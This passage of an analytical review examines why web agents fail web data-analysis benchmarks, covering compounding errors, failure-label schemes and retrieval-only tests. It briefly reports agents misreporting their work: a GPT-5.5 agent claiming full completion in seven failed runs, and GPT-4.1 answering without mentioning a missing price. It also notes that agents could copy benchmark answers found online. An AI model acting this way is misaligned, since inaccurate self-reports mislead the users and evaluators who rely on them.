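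Grouping the tasks by subject explains a little more of the gap. The agent scored highest on energy and climate, at 34.5%, which is still 47 points below the WebVoyager score. Judging from the percentages, that subject appears to include only 29 tasks. With fine enough groups, task mix could explain any score, since one group could hold exactly the tasks the agent completed. The calculation therefore shows only that the paper's own categories account for little of what makes WebDS hard for this agent.

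The formula matches the GPT-5.1 result less closely. The tier scores give 21.3%, but the paper reports 22.2%, a difference of about eight tasks, which is too large to be rounding. To get 22.2%, easy tasks would have to make up 32% of the total instead of 28%. This could happen if some harder runs never finished and the team left them out, though the paper doesn't mention it. With GPT-5.1, the agent scored 38.1% on easy tasks, so tier mix matters more for this model than for GPT-4o.

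### Compounding errors

Suppose that a task consists of n sub-tasks, that the agent completes each with probability p, and that success on one has no effect on the others. The agent then completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. To reach a given success rate s, the number of sub-tasks must be

n = ln s / ln p.

If each sub-task is about as hard as a whole WebVoyager task, then p = 0.811. A 12.9% success rate would require ln 0.129 / ln 0.811 = 9.8, or about ten sub-tasks. Some WebDS tasks may be that long, such as those that involve fitting and comparing two forecasts. The easy tier's 21.9% would require about seven sub-tasks, but easy tasks use one source on one website and need no tools. For example, finding Apple's lowest share price between 2000 and 2020 means opening the right chart, setting the dates and reading off a value. If each of these three steps were as hard as a full WebVoyager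 task, the agent should still succeed 53% of the time.

The result depends heavily on p, and the audits of WebVoyager suggest that 81.1% is too high:

| Estimate of p | Sub-tasks needed for 12.9% | Sub-tasks needed for 21.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 89.1% (company's WebVoyager score) | 17.7 | 13.2 |
| 81.1% (score in the WebDS introduction) | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 74% (corrected for removed tasks and lenient grading) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
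| 48% (also without tasks that one search can solve) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 30.0% (Online-Mind2Web) | 1.7 | 1.3 |

At 48%, compounding looks much more plausible, because an easy task would need only two sub-tasks. But in that row, harder sub-tasks (the lower p) explain most of the fall, from 81% to 48%, and length explains the rest, from 48% to 22%. Whichever estimate is right, WebDS must be harder than the average WebVoyager task in some way other than length.

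Compounding errors also don't explain the scores within WebDS. If the agent completes 21.9% of single-source tasks, compounding predicts that it should complete 0.219², or 4.8%, of tasks that combine two sources. It completed 11.6% of the tasks that needed several sources within one site, even though many of these also had other features that should make them harder. Compounding therefore overestimates the drop from one source to several, although it underestimates the drop from WebVoyager to the easy tier.

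### Why sub-tasks are not independent

The exact probability of completing every sub-task is

P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁),

where Aᵢ means that sub-task i succeeds and the bar means "given that". The simple formula replaces every factor with p. In practice the later factors can be higher or lower.

Task completion rates are often higher than the compounding formula predicts because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that has completed one step on a website is probably on a site it can handle, so it is more likely to complete the next step. Suppose that each task has ten sub-tasks, and that an agent completes every sub-task in half of its tasks and 62.2% of the sub-tasks in the other half. Its average sub-task success rate is 81.1%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 12% of tasks (0.811^10), but it completes about 50%.

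Agents can also recover from errors. If a search returns shoes instead of shirts, the agent can see the mistake and search again. If it notices and repairs half of its failed sub-tasks, its success rate per sub-task rises from 81.1% to 90.6%, and its chance of completing all ten sub-tasks rises from 12% to 37%.

A misread number, like the wrong arrivals figure in the tourism example, makes everything calculated from it wrong. The error is hard to recover from because nothing on the next page looks wrong. The formula already assumes that a single error makes the task fail, so misread numbers don't lower the success rate below pⁿ, but they make it less likely that the agent will recover and do better than pⁿ.

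Multiplying the accuracies of individual results is also misleading when one error spreads to several of them. Suppose a report contains five figures calculated from one table entry, which the agent reads correctly 80% of the time. If the agent makes no other mistakes, each figure is right 80% of the time, and so is the whole set. Treating the figures as independent would put the chance that all five are right at 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

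The success rate falls below pⁿ when the same sub-task becomes harder inside a longer task. A longer task may fill the model's input with old pages or give the model more instructions and interim results to track. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens and how much it matters.

### Long chains of simple steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task that involves almost no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers. At each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

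The team tested seven open models that answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce the same result, but accuracy fell as the runs went on, even though the team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

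To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors. The errors did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

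Reasoning models could also do far more steps at once. GPT-5 could add up lists of up to 2,176 words in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate is constant, it makes about one mistake in 10,000 additions, so it should add up the comment counts of 40 forum posts correctly 99.6% of the time. Compounding errors in arithmetic therefore can't explain why GPT-5 fails many of the chores in WebChoreArena, where its usual mistakes were miscounts and missed pages.

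The running-sum task resembles the extraction and calculation stages of web data analysis, but the model gets all the data as clean text and never has to decide what to look up. For more realistic evidence, the team read notes on failed runs from other benchmarks and judged that roughly a third of the failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled self-conditioning. This is weak evidence for self-conditioning because an agent that keeps rephrasing a bad search may simply have a bad plan. The team also acknowledges that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

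In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly small or older models on four artificial tasks in 10,664 runs. A constant success rate per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, pooled over the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered from an error.

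One of the tasks is somewhat like following links on a website. The agent must follow a hidden chain of items, and it learns where to go next only by inspecting the current item. If the success rate per step is constant, doubling the length squares the overall success rate, which gives a simple check on the results:

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
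| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |

Judging from the percentages, each cell seems to have had only about 15 runs, but the drops for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B are hard to attribute to chance. On this task, these two models did worse on long chains than compounding errors alone would predict. Formatting may be part of the cause, since 21% of all runs in the study included a reply that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and that share rose with chain length.

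Mittal also projects a 36% success rate on tasks as long as WebArena's, taken as 15 steps, from an average success rate of 61% per step. But succeeding at 61% of steps would give a success rate of less than 0.1% over 15 steps (0.61¹⁵). The projection probably averages separate curves for each model and task, so at long lengths it mostly reflects the combinations that almost never fail. Either way, it isn't a valid estimate for web agents, because it assumes that a step in a browser is as hard as a step in these artificial tasks.

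The two studies disagree about whether agents should keep a shorter record of earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues found that a shorter record improved accuracy on running sums, where the model needs only the latest total from earlier steps. Mittal found that success declined faster with a shorter record, and attributed this to the agent losing its earlier reasoning. Web data analysis is usually closer to Mittal's case, because the agent may need a figure or definition from many pages ago.

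### The half-life hypothesis

Compounding can also operate over time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and measured how often agents completed them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate for each minute of human working time fitted the results well. Each agent would then have a half-life T, and its success rate on a task that takes a person t minutes would be

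S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

If an agent's failure rate is constant, it should reach 80% success on tasks about a third as long as those on which it reaches 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% on 59-minute tasks, so it should have reached 80% on 19-minute tasks, but it did so at 15 minutes. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the 80% lengths were generally four to six times shorter than the 50% lengths, a wider gap than the roughly threefold one that a constant failure rate predicts.

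Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible curve fitted the data better. For every model, that curve implied that the failure rate falls as a task continues. That would be encouraging for long web tasks, because an agent would become less likely to fail with each page it got through.

But the curve doesn't establish this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same curve, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes. The agent completes 34% of one-hour tasks and 22% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would predict only 11% for the two-hour tasks, the square of the one-hour rate. The failure rate seems to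 fall with time, even though it is constant within every task, because almost all the long tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind.

All these curves also assume that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao tested this with chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48. For both models, the largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

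The web agents in MMInA failed the first hop more often when more hops followed. A web data task that needs ten figures usually has longer instructions than one that needs two, so each figure may be harder to get right even before errors accumulate.

The time a task takes a person is also a poor measure of difficulty across different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated the length of task that leading agents could complete half of the time. The lengths for WebArena and for OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. At that ratio, an agent that completed half of the programming tasks that take a person an hour would complete half of the web tasks that take about a minute. A gap this large suggests that length is not the main source of difficulty.

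The web estimates are rough because METR lacked results for individual WebArena tasks and assumed that success falls with task length there as it does in software. METR's own results show that this assumption can be wrong, because the length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it. Length may also matter little for some questions about web data. If a site can show the lowest price in any period, a question about 20 years takes no more steps than a question about one year.

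### Chained tasks in browsers and APIs

The most direct test of compounding errors is to run sub-tasks alone and then in a chain. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, using small browser tasks such as ticking boxes, entering a password and closing a dialog. They built 50 longer tasks, each joining two to eight of the small ones.

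Three agents that relied on prompting, mostly with GPT-3.5, completed 94.0% of the short tasks on average but only 24.9% of the longer tasks that combined them. If errors simply compounded, a 94.0% success rate on each sub-task would give 88% for two sub-tasks and still 61% for eight. The agents often skipped steps, and they had worked examples for the short tasks but not for most of the combinations. Models trained on the short tasks had a smaller drop, from 85.4% to 54.8%.

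The order of the instructions also affected success. When Furuta and colleagues wrote "do B after A" instead of "do A, then B", the prompted agents' success rate fell from 24.9% to 18.0% and the trained models' from 54.8% to 31.0%. The sub-tasks and the order of doing them were the same, so the scores would not have changed if the sub-tasks were independent. Multiplying the success rates of the short tasks helped predict which longer tasks were hard (a correlation of 0.69), but the predicted success rates were far too high. The models are old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current agents.

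*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a newer test with a much stronger model, found the opposite. Its agents carry out long workflows by sending requests to software instead of using a browser. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the segments when it ran them alone. If failures were independent, it would complete 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%.

Part of this difference comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final result and the checks that later steps depend on are correct, so an agent can pass despite missing an intermediate check that would have failed it on a single segment. *APIFlow-Bench* doesn't separate this effect from genuine recovery. Similarly, an agent could make a harmless mistake on a web data task and still pass if only the final answer is graded.

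Browsing has some risks that these workflows lack. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) points out that longer sessions give more opportunities for pop-ups, half-loaded pages and mistaken beliefs about what is on the screen. Because these risks depend partly on browsing time, a slow agent may face more of them than a fast one on the same task.

Failures caused by step limits can also look like compounding errors. *Odysseys* (2026), the benchmark of long tasks on live websites, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of tasks within 100 steps, 59.5% within 150 and 76.5% within 200. More steps wouldn't help an agent that had already made a fatal error, so about 32 percentage points of the apparent failures at 100 steps came from runs that could still succeed. Even at 200 steps, 14.5% of runs reached the limit.

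## What failed runs show

Task mix and compounding errors help predict how often an agent will fail, but not what it will do wrong. Several teams have studied this by reading the trajectories of failed runs and sorting the failures into categories. The two studies closest to web data analysis appear to disagree about navigation, in large part because the teams defined and counted failures differently. Navigation accounts for 4.4% of the failures on WebDS, while 90% of the failed runs on GTA did not reach every page they needed.

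### Failures on WebDS

Hsu and colleagues read 764 failed runs and sorted them by their main problem:

| Category | Runs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 309 | 40.2% | The agent opened the right document but left out its 12% figure for bias in generative AI |
| Query interpretation | 221 | 28.8% | The task asked for a growth figure, and the agent described general research trends |
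| Effort allocation | 97 | 12.6% | The agent gave up on MusicBrainz and took a wrong count of an artist's releases from Wikipedia |
| Failed repetition | 49 | 6.4% | The agent repeated a search for dozens of steps although its filter had not taken effect |
| Other | 42 | 5.5% | Small formatting problems, or several errors with no main one |
| Navigation | 34 | 4.4% | The agent went to the American Physical Therapy Association instead of the American Public Transportation Association |
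| Interface feedback | 16 | 2.1% | The agent kept trying to set a search field to "Abstract", and the site did not register it |

The counts add up to 768, and the percentages use that total. Either the figure of 764 is a mistake or a few runs have two labels.

In a groundedness failure, the agent has useful information at some point but misreads it, leaves it out, contradicts it, or relies on a similar but wrong document. In a query interpretation failure, the agent misunderstands the request or answers only part of it. Effort allocation failures often involve too little work, such as drawing a conclusion from the first table the agent finds. In a navigation failure, the agent ends up at the wrong organisation, dataset or section of a site although the right one was available.

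The team concludes that agents often find the right place but fail to use it properly. The counts support this, but in the main text the team also attributes the weak results to "frequent UI handling failures". The counts fit this explanation less well, because interface feedback is the rarest category, and adding navigation and failed repetition brings the total to only 12.9%.

Hsu and colleagues don't report which agents produced the runs or whether a second person checked the labels. Six of the ten agents in their results completed less than 2% of the tasks, so many of the labels may describe agents that were never close to succeeding.

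### Failures on GTA

Huang and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 failed tasks, some of which had more than one problem. In 90, the agent did not reach all the pages the question required, often because it followed the wrong links or kept returning to the same pages. In 40, it answered too early, for example after finding only one of two numbers it had to compare. In 40, it relied too much on a site's search box, often entering poor queries that returned irrelevant pages.

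A missed page is something the agent failed to do, whereas an early stop is a reason for the failure. An agent that stops early will usually miss a page too, so the same mistake is labeled as both.

### One run under six schemes

Other teams classify failures differently. *OSReward* (2026), a study of automatic judges for agents that operate computers, puts both early stopping and repetitive loops under reasoning and planning. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on a family of web agents, uses a list of more than 25 error types that has no category for navigation.

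Take the GTA question about the combined price of two pairs of football boots. Suppose an agent looks up the first pair ($110), assumes that the second ($130) costs the same and answers $220. Going by each team's definitions, the run would probably get these labels:

| Scheme | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Missed a required page; stopped early |
| Hsu and colleagues | Effort allocation, or groundedness |
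| Miyai and colleagues | Navigation error |
| *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* | Premature answer, or unsupported guess |
| *OSReward* | Reasoning and planning error |
| Awadallah and colleagues | Incomplete task execution; invented fact |

Miyai and colleagues would call this a navigation error because they use the term for answering without enough exploration. Hsu and colleagues would not, because the agent never went to a wrong place.

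### How much the definitions explain

If Huang and colleagues had allowed only one label per run and had always preferred a reason (early stopping or over-reliance on search) to a missed page, between 10 and 60 of the 100 runs would have been labeled as a missed page. The count would be 10 if the two reasons covered 80 runs, the most they could, and 60 if they always occurred together. The low end is not far from the 4.4% on WebDS, since a share of 10% in a sample of 100 has a standard error of three points.

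Relabelling the WebDS runs in the same way as GTA probably wouldn't close the gap. An agent could have missed a page in any run labelled navigation, interface feedback, effort allocation, failed repetition or query interpretation, but these add up to only 417 runs, or 54%. To reach 90%, the agents would also have to have missed a page in all 42 "other" runs and three-quarters of the groundedness runs. That is unlikely, because Hsu and colleagues mostly apply the groundedness label to agents that reached the relevant page.

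The tasks probably explain part of the rest, since many WebDS tasks need only one source. GTA also has no category for misread data, so if an agent misses one page and misreads another, its counts include only the missed page. The agents also differed. Hsu and colleagues changed how Browser Use finds links, which should have prevented some navigation failures, and Huang and colleagues report no such changes. The language model is a less likely explanation because both studies used GPT-4o, though WebDS also tested others.

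So the 4.4% is poor evidence that agents find data easily, and the 90% is poor evidence that finding pages is their main problem. But both studies describe agents that answer without all the information they need.

### The same mistakes on navigation tasks

Xue and colleagues analysed failures on Online-Mind2Web, focusing on Operator, the best agent they tested. Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of its failures, and departures from the intended route through the site for 19.6%. In one run, the task asked for used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, but Operator set the filter to 2001 to 2012.

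Hsu and colleagues might label a mistake like this in a data analysis task as a groundedness error (the agent used a similar but wrong dataset) or a query interpretation error (it used the wrong time span). Few people would guess from either label that a filter caused the mistake.

The share of filter errors may also depend on the grading rules. WebJudge, the team's automatic judge, has instructions to fail a run if its filter is broader or narrower than the task specifies. It also has to reject many keyword searches that contain all the requirements, since such a search can't guarantee that every result fits. If the human graders were as strict, some of the failed runs may have found suitable items anyway.

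The weaker agents made different mistakes, often ignoring requirements, repeating actions, stopping early or relying on a single keyword search. When the task was to find Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan, Browser Use listed cars in Wisconsin and California as matches.

Hsu and colleagues describe poor grounding, repetition and shortcuts as new failure modes that WebDS exposes. Xue and colleagues found much the same behaviour on navigation tasks, so these problems are not specific to data analysis.

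### Whether the agent reached the page

WebChoreArena's checkpoints are less open to interpretation than failure labels, because a program can check whether an agent visited a given address. On three of the four sites, the percentages suggest that only some tasks had a checkpoint. The store's back office seems to have one for all 132 tasks, so its figures allow a rough split of the failures. If no agent could solve a task without visiting the page, the figures from Miyai and colleagues give:

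| Model in BrowserGym | Tasks where it missed the page | Failed tasks | Missed pages as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 129 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 74 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 51 | 69% |

GPT-5 missed the page less often than GPT-4o, but missed pages make up almost twice the share of its failures because its other failures fell by a much larger proportion. An agent can therefore get better at navigation even as navigation failures become a larger share of its total failures.

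The shares in the table are upper limits because some tasks may have a second route. In one failed task, GPT-5 had to average the ratings of all bra products. It filtered a list of every review instead of opening a report that groups reviews by product. Miyai and colleagues call the report the more efficient route, which suggests that the list could also have worked.

The team also read GPT-5's failed runs but published examples instead of counts. GPT-5 checked only about half of the pages before answering which GitLab project had the most open issues. It ignored the dates when asked for the most active contributor to a project in 2021 and 2022. In another task, it lost count while sorting a user's 600 latest posts by forum.

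### Failures of 2026 models

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* classifies 102 failed runs of GPT-5.5. Each run gets one main label for its first consequential error, the earliest action, omission or false belief that made success materially less likely. The most common error, in 32 runs, was scrolling up and down without finding anything new. Thirteen runs ended before the agent reached the necessary page or state, and in another 13 the agent answered before it had the evidence. The first error was an incorrect value or item in only six runs, and a loop between pages in two.

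Repetition of any kind appeared in 44 runs, or 43%, compared with 6.4% on WebDS. The scaffold is probably responsible for many of the loops, and the limit of 25 steps made them more damaging. The GPT-5.5 agent completed only 38% of the tasks, while ColorBrowserAgent completed 73% on the same benchmark with the older GPT-5, so the higher rate of repetition doesn't show that newer models repeat themselves more.

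The agent had often done a good part of the work before it failed. The auditors split each task into smaller goals and checked which ones the agent had met. In 40 failed runs that used up all their steps, the agent had met an average of 56% of these goals at its best point, and never all of them. The agent's own notes were less reliable, since in seven of the 102 failed runs it reported 100% completion.

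Awadallah and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they applied one error list to three benchmarks. A language model read each run and could give it several labels. The percentages for GPT-5.4 appear to be shares of the runs in which the judge found an error:

| Error | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete task execution | 72.2% | 80.3% | 91.5% |
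| Wrong values or unmet requirements | 13.1% | 17.0% | 25.9% |
| Answer contradicts the evidence | 11.3% | 15.2% | 19.2% |
| Invented fact in the answer | 11.5% | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Computational mistake | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The label "incomplete task execution" includes stopping early, skipping steps and leaving out part of the task. It applies to 72.2% of the failed runs even on WebVoyager, which has no multi-hop tasks. Because the label is so broad, a share close to GTA's 90% does not necessarily show that combining pages is the difficulty.

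GPT-5.4 contradicted the evidence much less often than Fara1.5-27B, a smaller Microsoft model whose figures were 27% to 43%. But GPT-5.4 had a higher share of incomplete work on all three benchmarks. Along with the WebChoreArena checkpoints, this suggests that failures have shifted from misusing data to not collecting all of it. The evidence is indirect, because no team has applied the same scheme to older and newer models on web data analysis. These benchmarks also rarely require much computation, so the near absence of computational mistakes is weak evidence about web data analysis.

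### What a shared coding scheme would need

Under a shared scheme, coders should record what happened before they assign a cause. For a data task, they could note whether the agent opened each source it needed, copied the right figures, calculated correctly and reported the result. In the football boots example, the agent opened one of two product pages, read $110 correctly, never saw $130, and correctly added the two numbers it used. Coders who disagree about the cause should still agree on these facts.

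The scheme also needs a rule for choosing the main cause of a failed run, and it is reasonable to choose the first consequential error. Coders should keep the other errors as secondary labels, because any of them might also have made the run fail.

Failures caused by faults in the benchmark need their own category, because coders would otherwise blame the agent for them. *WebNavigator* (2026), which introduces an agent with a built-in map of each website, attributes 19.8% of that agent's failures on WebArena to annotation or environment errors.

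Shared definitions would prevent some misunderstandings. WebDS uses "groundedness" to mean how well the answer fits the data, while the Microsoft list uses "grounding error" to mean that the agent chose the right button but clicked in the wrong place. GPT-5.4 made such clicking errors in 17% to 31% of the runs, and a reader could easily mistake them for misread data.

At least two people should label a sample independently. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one label is very common, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

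κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In *MobileWeave* (2026), two authors labelled 50 failed runs of phone agents and agreed on 90%, for a kappa of 0.86. That is high, and it suggests that people can label failures consistently under a good scheme. Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report agreement on their failure labels.

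Reading trajectories is slow. In *AgentRx* (2026), a study of how to diagnose agent failures, people spent 62.5 hours on 170 runs, or about 22 minutes each. At that rate, one person would need about 280 hours for the 764 WebDS runs. Language models can now do much of this work. *MobileWeave* used GPT-6 Astra with written definitions and tie-breaking rules, and the model agreed with the two authors on 94% and 96% of the runs. High agreement shows that the model and the authors applied the rules consistently, but the rules could still identify the wrong cause.

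### Which repair would help

Even reliable failure labels don't show which repair would help most. If an agent misses one page and misreads another, the run will still fail if only one problem is fixed. If a label records only the first error, fixing it may reveal another. To find out how much a problem matters, researchers have to remove it and run the agent again.

*WebNavigator* comes close to such a test. A program maps each site beforehand, so the agent can describe the page it wants and jump straight to it. With GPT-4o, this agent completed 49.9% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 42.9% for AgentOccam in the team's own test. On tasks that span several sites, it completed 50.0%, compared with 25.0% for AgentOccam. Finding pages therefore seems to matter a great deal when a task involves several sites and much less otherwise, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

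The remaining failures fit this reading. In 58.7% of its failures with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent reached the right page but could not complete the task there. It chose a wrong page or none in 12.4%, and ran out of steps in another 9.1%.

Written directions helped less than the map. The WebArena-Lite auditors gave GPT-5.5 guides that described useful routes and required fields but not the answers. With the guides, the agent solved 63 of the 165 tasks, up from 57. It solved 20 tasks that it had failed without them, but failed 14 that it had solved. Some guides sent it to the wrong page. Each task was run only once per condition, so the net gain of six could easily be chance.

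## Testing retrieval and data analysis separately

When an agent fails a combined task, it is often hard to tell whether it couldn't find the data or couldn't use it. Separate tests avoid this problem. Some benchmarks test only whether agents can find information on the web, while others provide the data and test the analysis. These benchmarks also have scores for newer models than the WebDS paper, which has none for any model after GPT-5.1.

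### Finding one hidden fact

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, politics and entertainment. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), which uses a smaller version of it, people wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to find but short and easy to check. A hypothetical question asks for a television series that ran for less than a year, was filmed in a town of under 5,000 people and had a composer who later became a judge. No single clue leads straight to the series, but an agent with a candidate can check each clue quickly.

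Scores have risen very fast. Yuan and colleagues list 0.6% for GPT-4o and 51.5% for Deep Research, a research agent that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra in its September 2026 announcement of the model.

GPT-4o scored near zero partly because the question writers selected questions that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of Deep Research could not answer. The later rise from 51.5% to 91.5% is better evidence of progress.

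Agents may also find the answers to public retrieval tests online. Kapoor and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 come across answers to AssistantBench tasks while searching. In these cases the models continued without using the answers, but another agent could copy them. OpenAI's announcement gives no details of how the company ran BrowseComp.

Some evidence suggests that retrieval is relatively easy for agents. On Yuan and colleagues' machine-generated websites, the 14 model configurations completed an average of 56.9% of information retrieval and analysis tasks, the second-highest average among seven subject areas, compared with 48.3% of shopping and other consumer tasks. Yuan and colleagues explain that the retrieval tasks mostly involve finding a price, date or statistic and rarely require several steps of reasoning.

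### Everyday research questions

The tasks in *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) are closer to what people ask of an assistant. The benchmark has 214 tasks collected from 53 people, including 35 experts in fields such as biology and law. Many are tasks the participants had recently done themselves, and crowd workers wrote variations on others. The answers are spread over 525 pages on 258 websites. One task is to find the Daniel Craig film with the highest IMDb rating among those that are under 150 minutes and on Netflix in the US. An agent has to gather information on several films and compare them, so the benchmark includes a little analysis as well as retrieval.

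The scoring gives partial credit, which makes the results easy to misread. If the correct number is A and the agent answers A′, the score is

max(0, 1 − log₁₀(max(A, A′) / min(A, A′))).

An agent that answers 200 when the correct answer is 100 scores 0.70. An average score of 30% therefore doesn't mean the agent answered 30% of the questions correctly.

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2% without web access, although only 8.3% of its answers matched the reference exactly. The team's own web agent, SPA, scored 11.1% with the same model, largely because it answered only 36% of the questions. The answers it did give were somewhat more accurate on average than the model's answers without web access. The best system used SPA's answer if there was one and the model's own guess otherwise. It scored 25.2% with GPT-4 Turbo and 26.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

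Browser Use with OpenAI's o3 later scored 38.8% on the 33 public tasks. This is a much smaller improvement than on BrowseComp, but o3 dates from April 2025, and technical faults probably lowered the score. In an automated review of the logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that 56% of failed runs, but only 2% of successful ones, ended with no final answer for reasons other than the step limit or repeated failed clicks. They take such endings as a sign that the browser or scaffold had crashed.

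In other runs, the agent found part of the data and treated it as complete. One task asked for snowfall over a ten-year period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found figures for only some of the years and based its answer on those. Another task asked which of three trading cards had fallen most in price. GPT-4.1 found the highest and lowest prices for two of the cards but not the highest price for the third. It named the card with the larger fall of the two, $57.26, without mentioning the missing price. The subtraction was correct, but the agent could not tell whether the third card had fallen further.

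### Collecting many facts

Data analysis often needs a whole table rather than one fact. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can fill in such tables from the web, using 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and five columns, so the agent must fill in 2,665 cells, none of them hard to find individually.

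An agent passes only if the whole table is correct. Wong and colleagues also report an F1 score for individual cells, which combines precision P (the share of the agent's cells that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct cells that the agent supplied):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The best system used o3 in a team, with one agent dividing up the work and others carrying out the parts. It produced a perfect table in 5.1% of attempts and had a cell F1 of 57.3%. In the same arrangement, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher F1 (62.2%) but produced fewer perfect tables (3.6%). People working alone produced perfect tables 20% of the time, with an F1 of 82.4%. They were tested on only 20 questions, so the 20% represents four tables.

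The pass rate makes agents look worse than they are. If an agent got each cell right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have a 37% chance of getting a 100-cell table entirely right. For a table of 939 cells, the average for the English tasks, the chance would be less than 0.01%. A pass rate of 5% is thus compatible with very good retrieval, and the cell scores are more informative.

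Those scores show that the agents did fall short, mostly because they missed data. Recall was well below precision in every group of tasks. The o3 team opened an average of 16 pages per task, and a single o3 agent opened about six. In a separate study by Wong and colleagues, people consulted 44 pages and spent 2.3 hours per task. They used some of those pages for double-checking, but an agent that opens six pages is unlikely to find nearly a thousand facts.

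With enough attempts, the cell F1 approached 80%. Wong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the individual facts but struggle to get all of them right at once. However, this F1 score counts only the best attempt at each task, and a user without the correct table can't tell which attempt that is.

Harder searches make the problem worse. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) combines wide collection with the kind of deep searching that BrowseComp requires and reports an average success rate of 2.39%. Both sets of results are from 2025, and the BrowseComp scores suggest newer models could do considerably better.

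### Questions about supplied data

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) tests data analysis without the web. Its 450 questions are based on the work of analysts at Adyen, a payments company. The agent receives a file of more than 138,000 payments, a list of over 1,000 fee rules, a manual and several smaller files, and it can run Python. Each answer is a number, a short phrase or a list.

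The 72 easy questions mostly need one data file. The 378 hard questions need several files and rules from the manual. Egg and colleagues tested models available in early 2025:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 6.1% |

None of these models had to find a website, operate a menu or read a number off a screen, yet they all failed at least 85% of the hard questions. Browsing problems therefore can't be the only reason agents from this period did badly on web data analysis.

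Egg and colleagues produced all 378 hard questions from 23 basic questions by changing details such as the merchant or month. If versions of the same question tend to pass or fail together, the standard error for the best score is closer to seven points than two. The scores would then be too imprecise to rank the leading models, but the drop from the easy questions would still be far too large for sampling error to explain. The team limited most models to ten steps and used simple prompts, and it describes the scores as a lower bound.

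### Working through a DABstep question

One hard question asks which fees applied to a shop called Belles_cookbook_store on the tenth day of 2023. The agent has to do the following:

1. Look up the shop's account type, business category and other details.
2. Find its payments on January 10. There were 37, with 17 different combinations of card scheme, credit or non-credit card, and authorisation code.
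3. Calculate the shop's figures for the whole month, including its fraud rate, because some fees apply only within a certain range.
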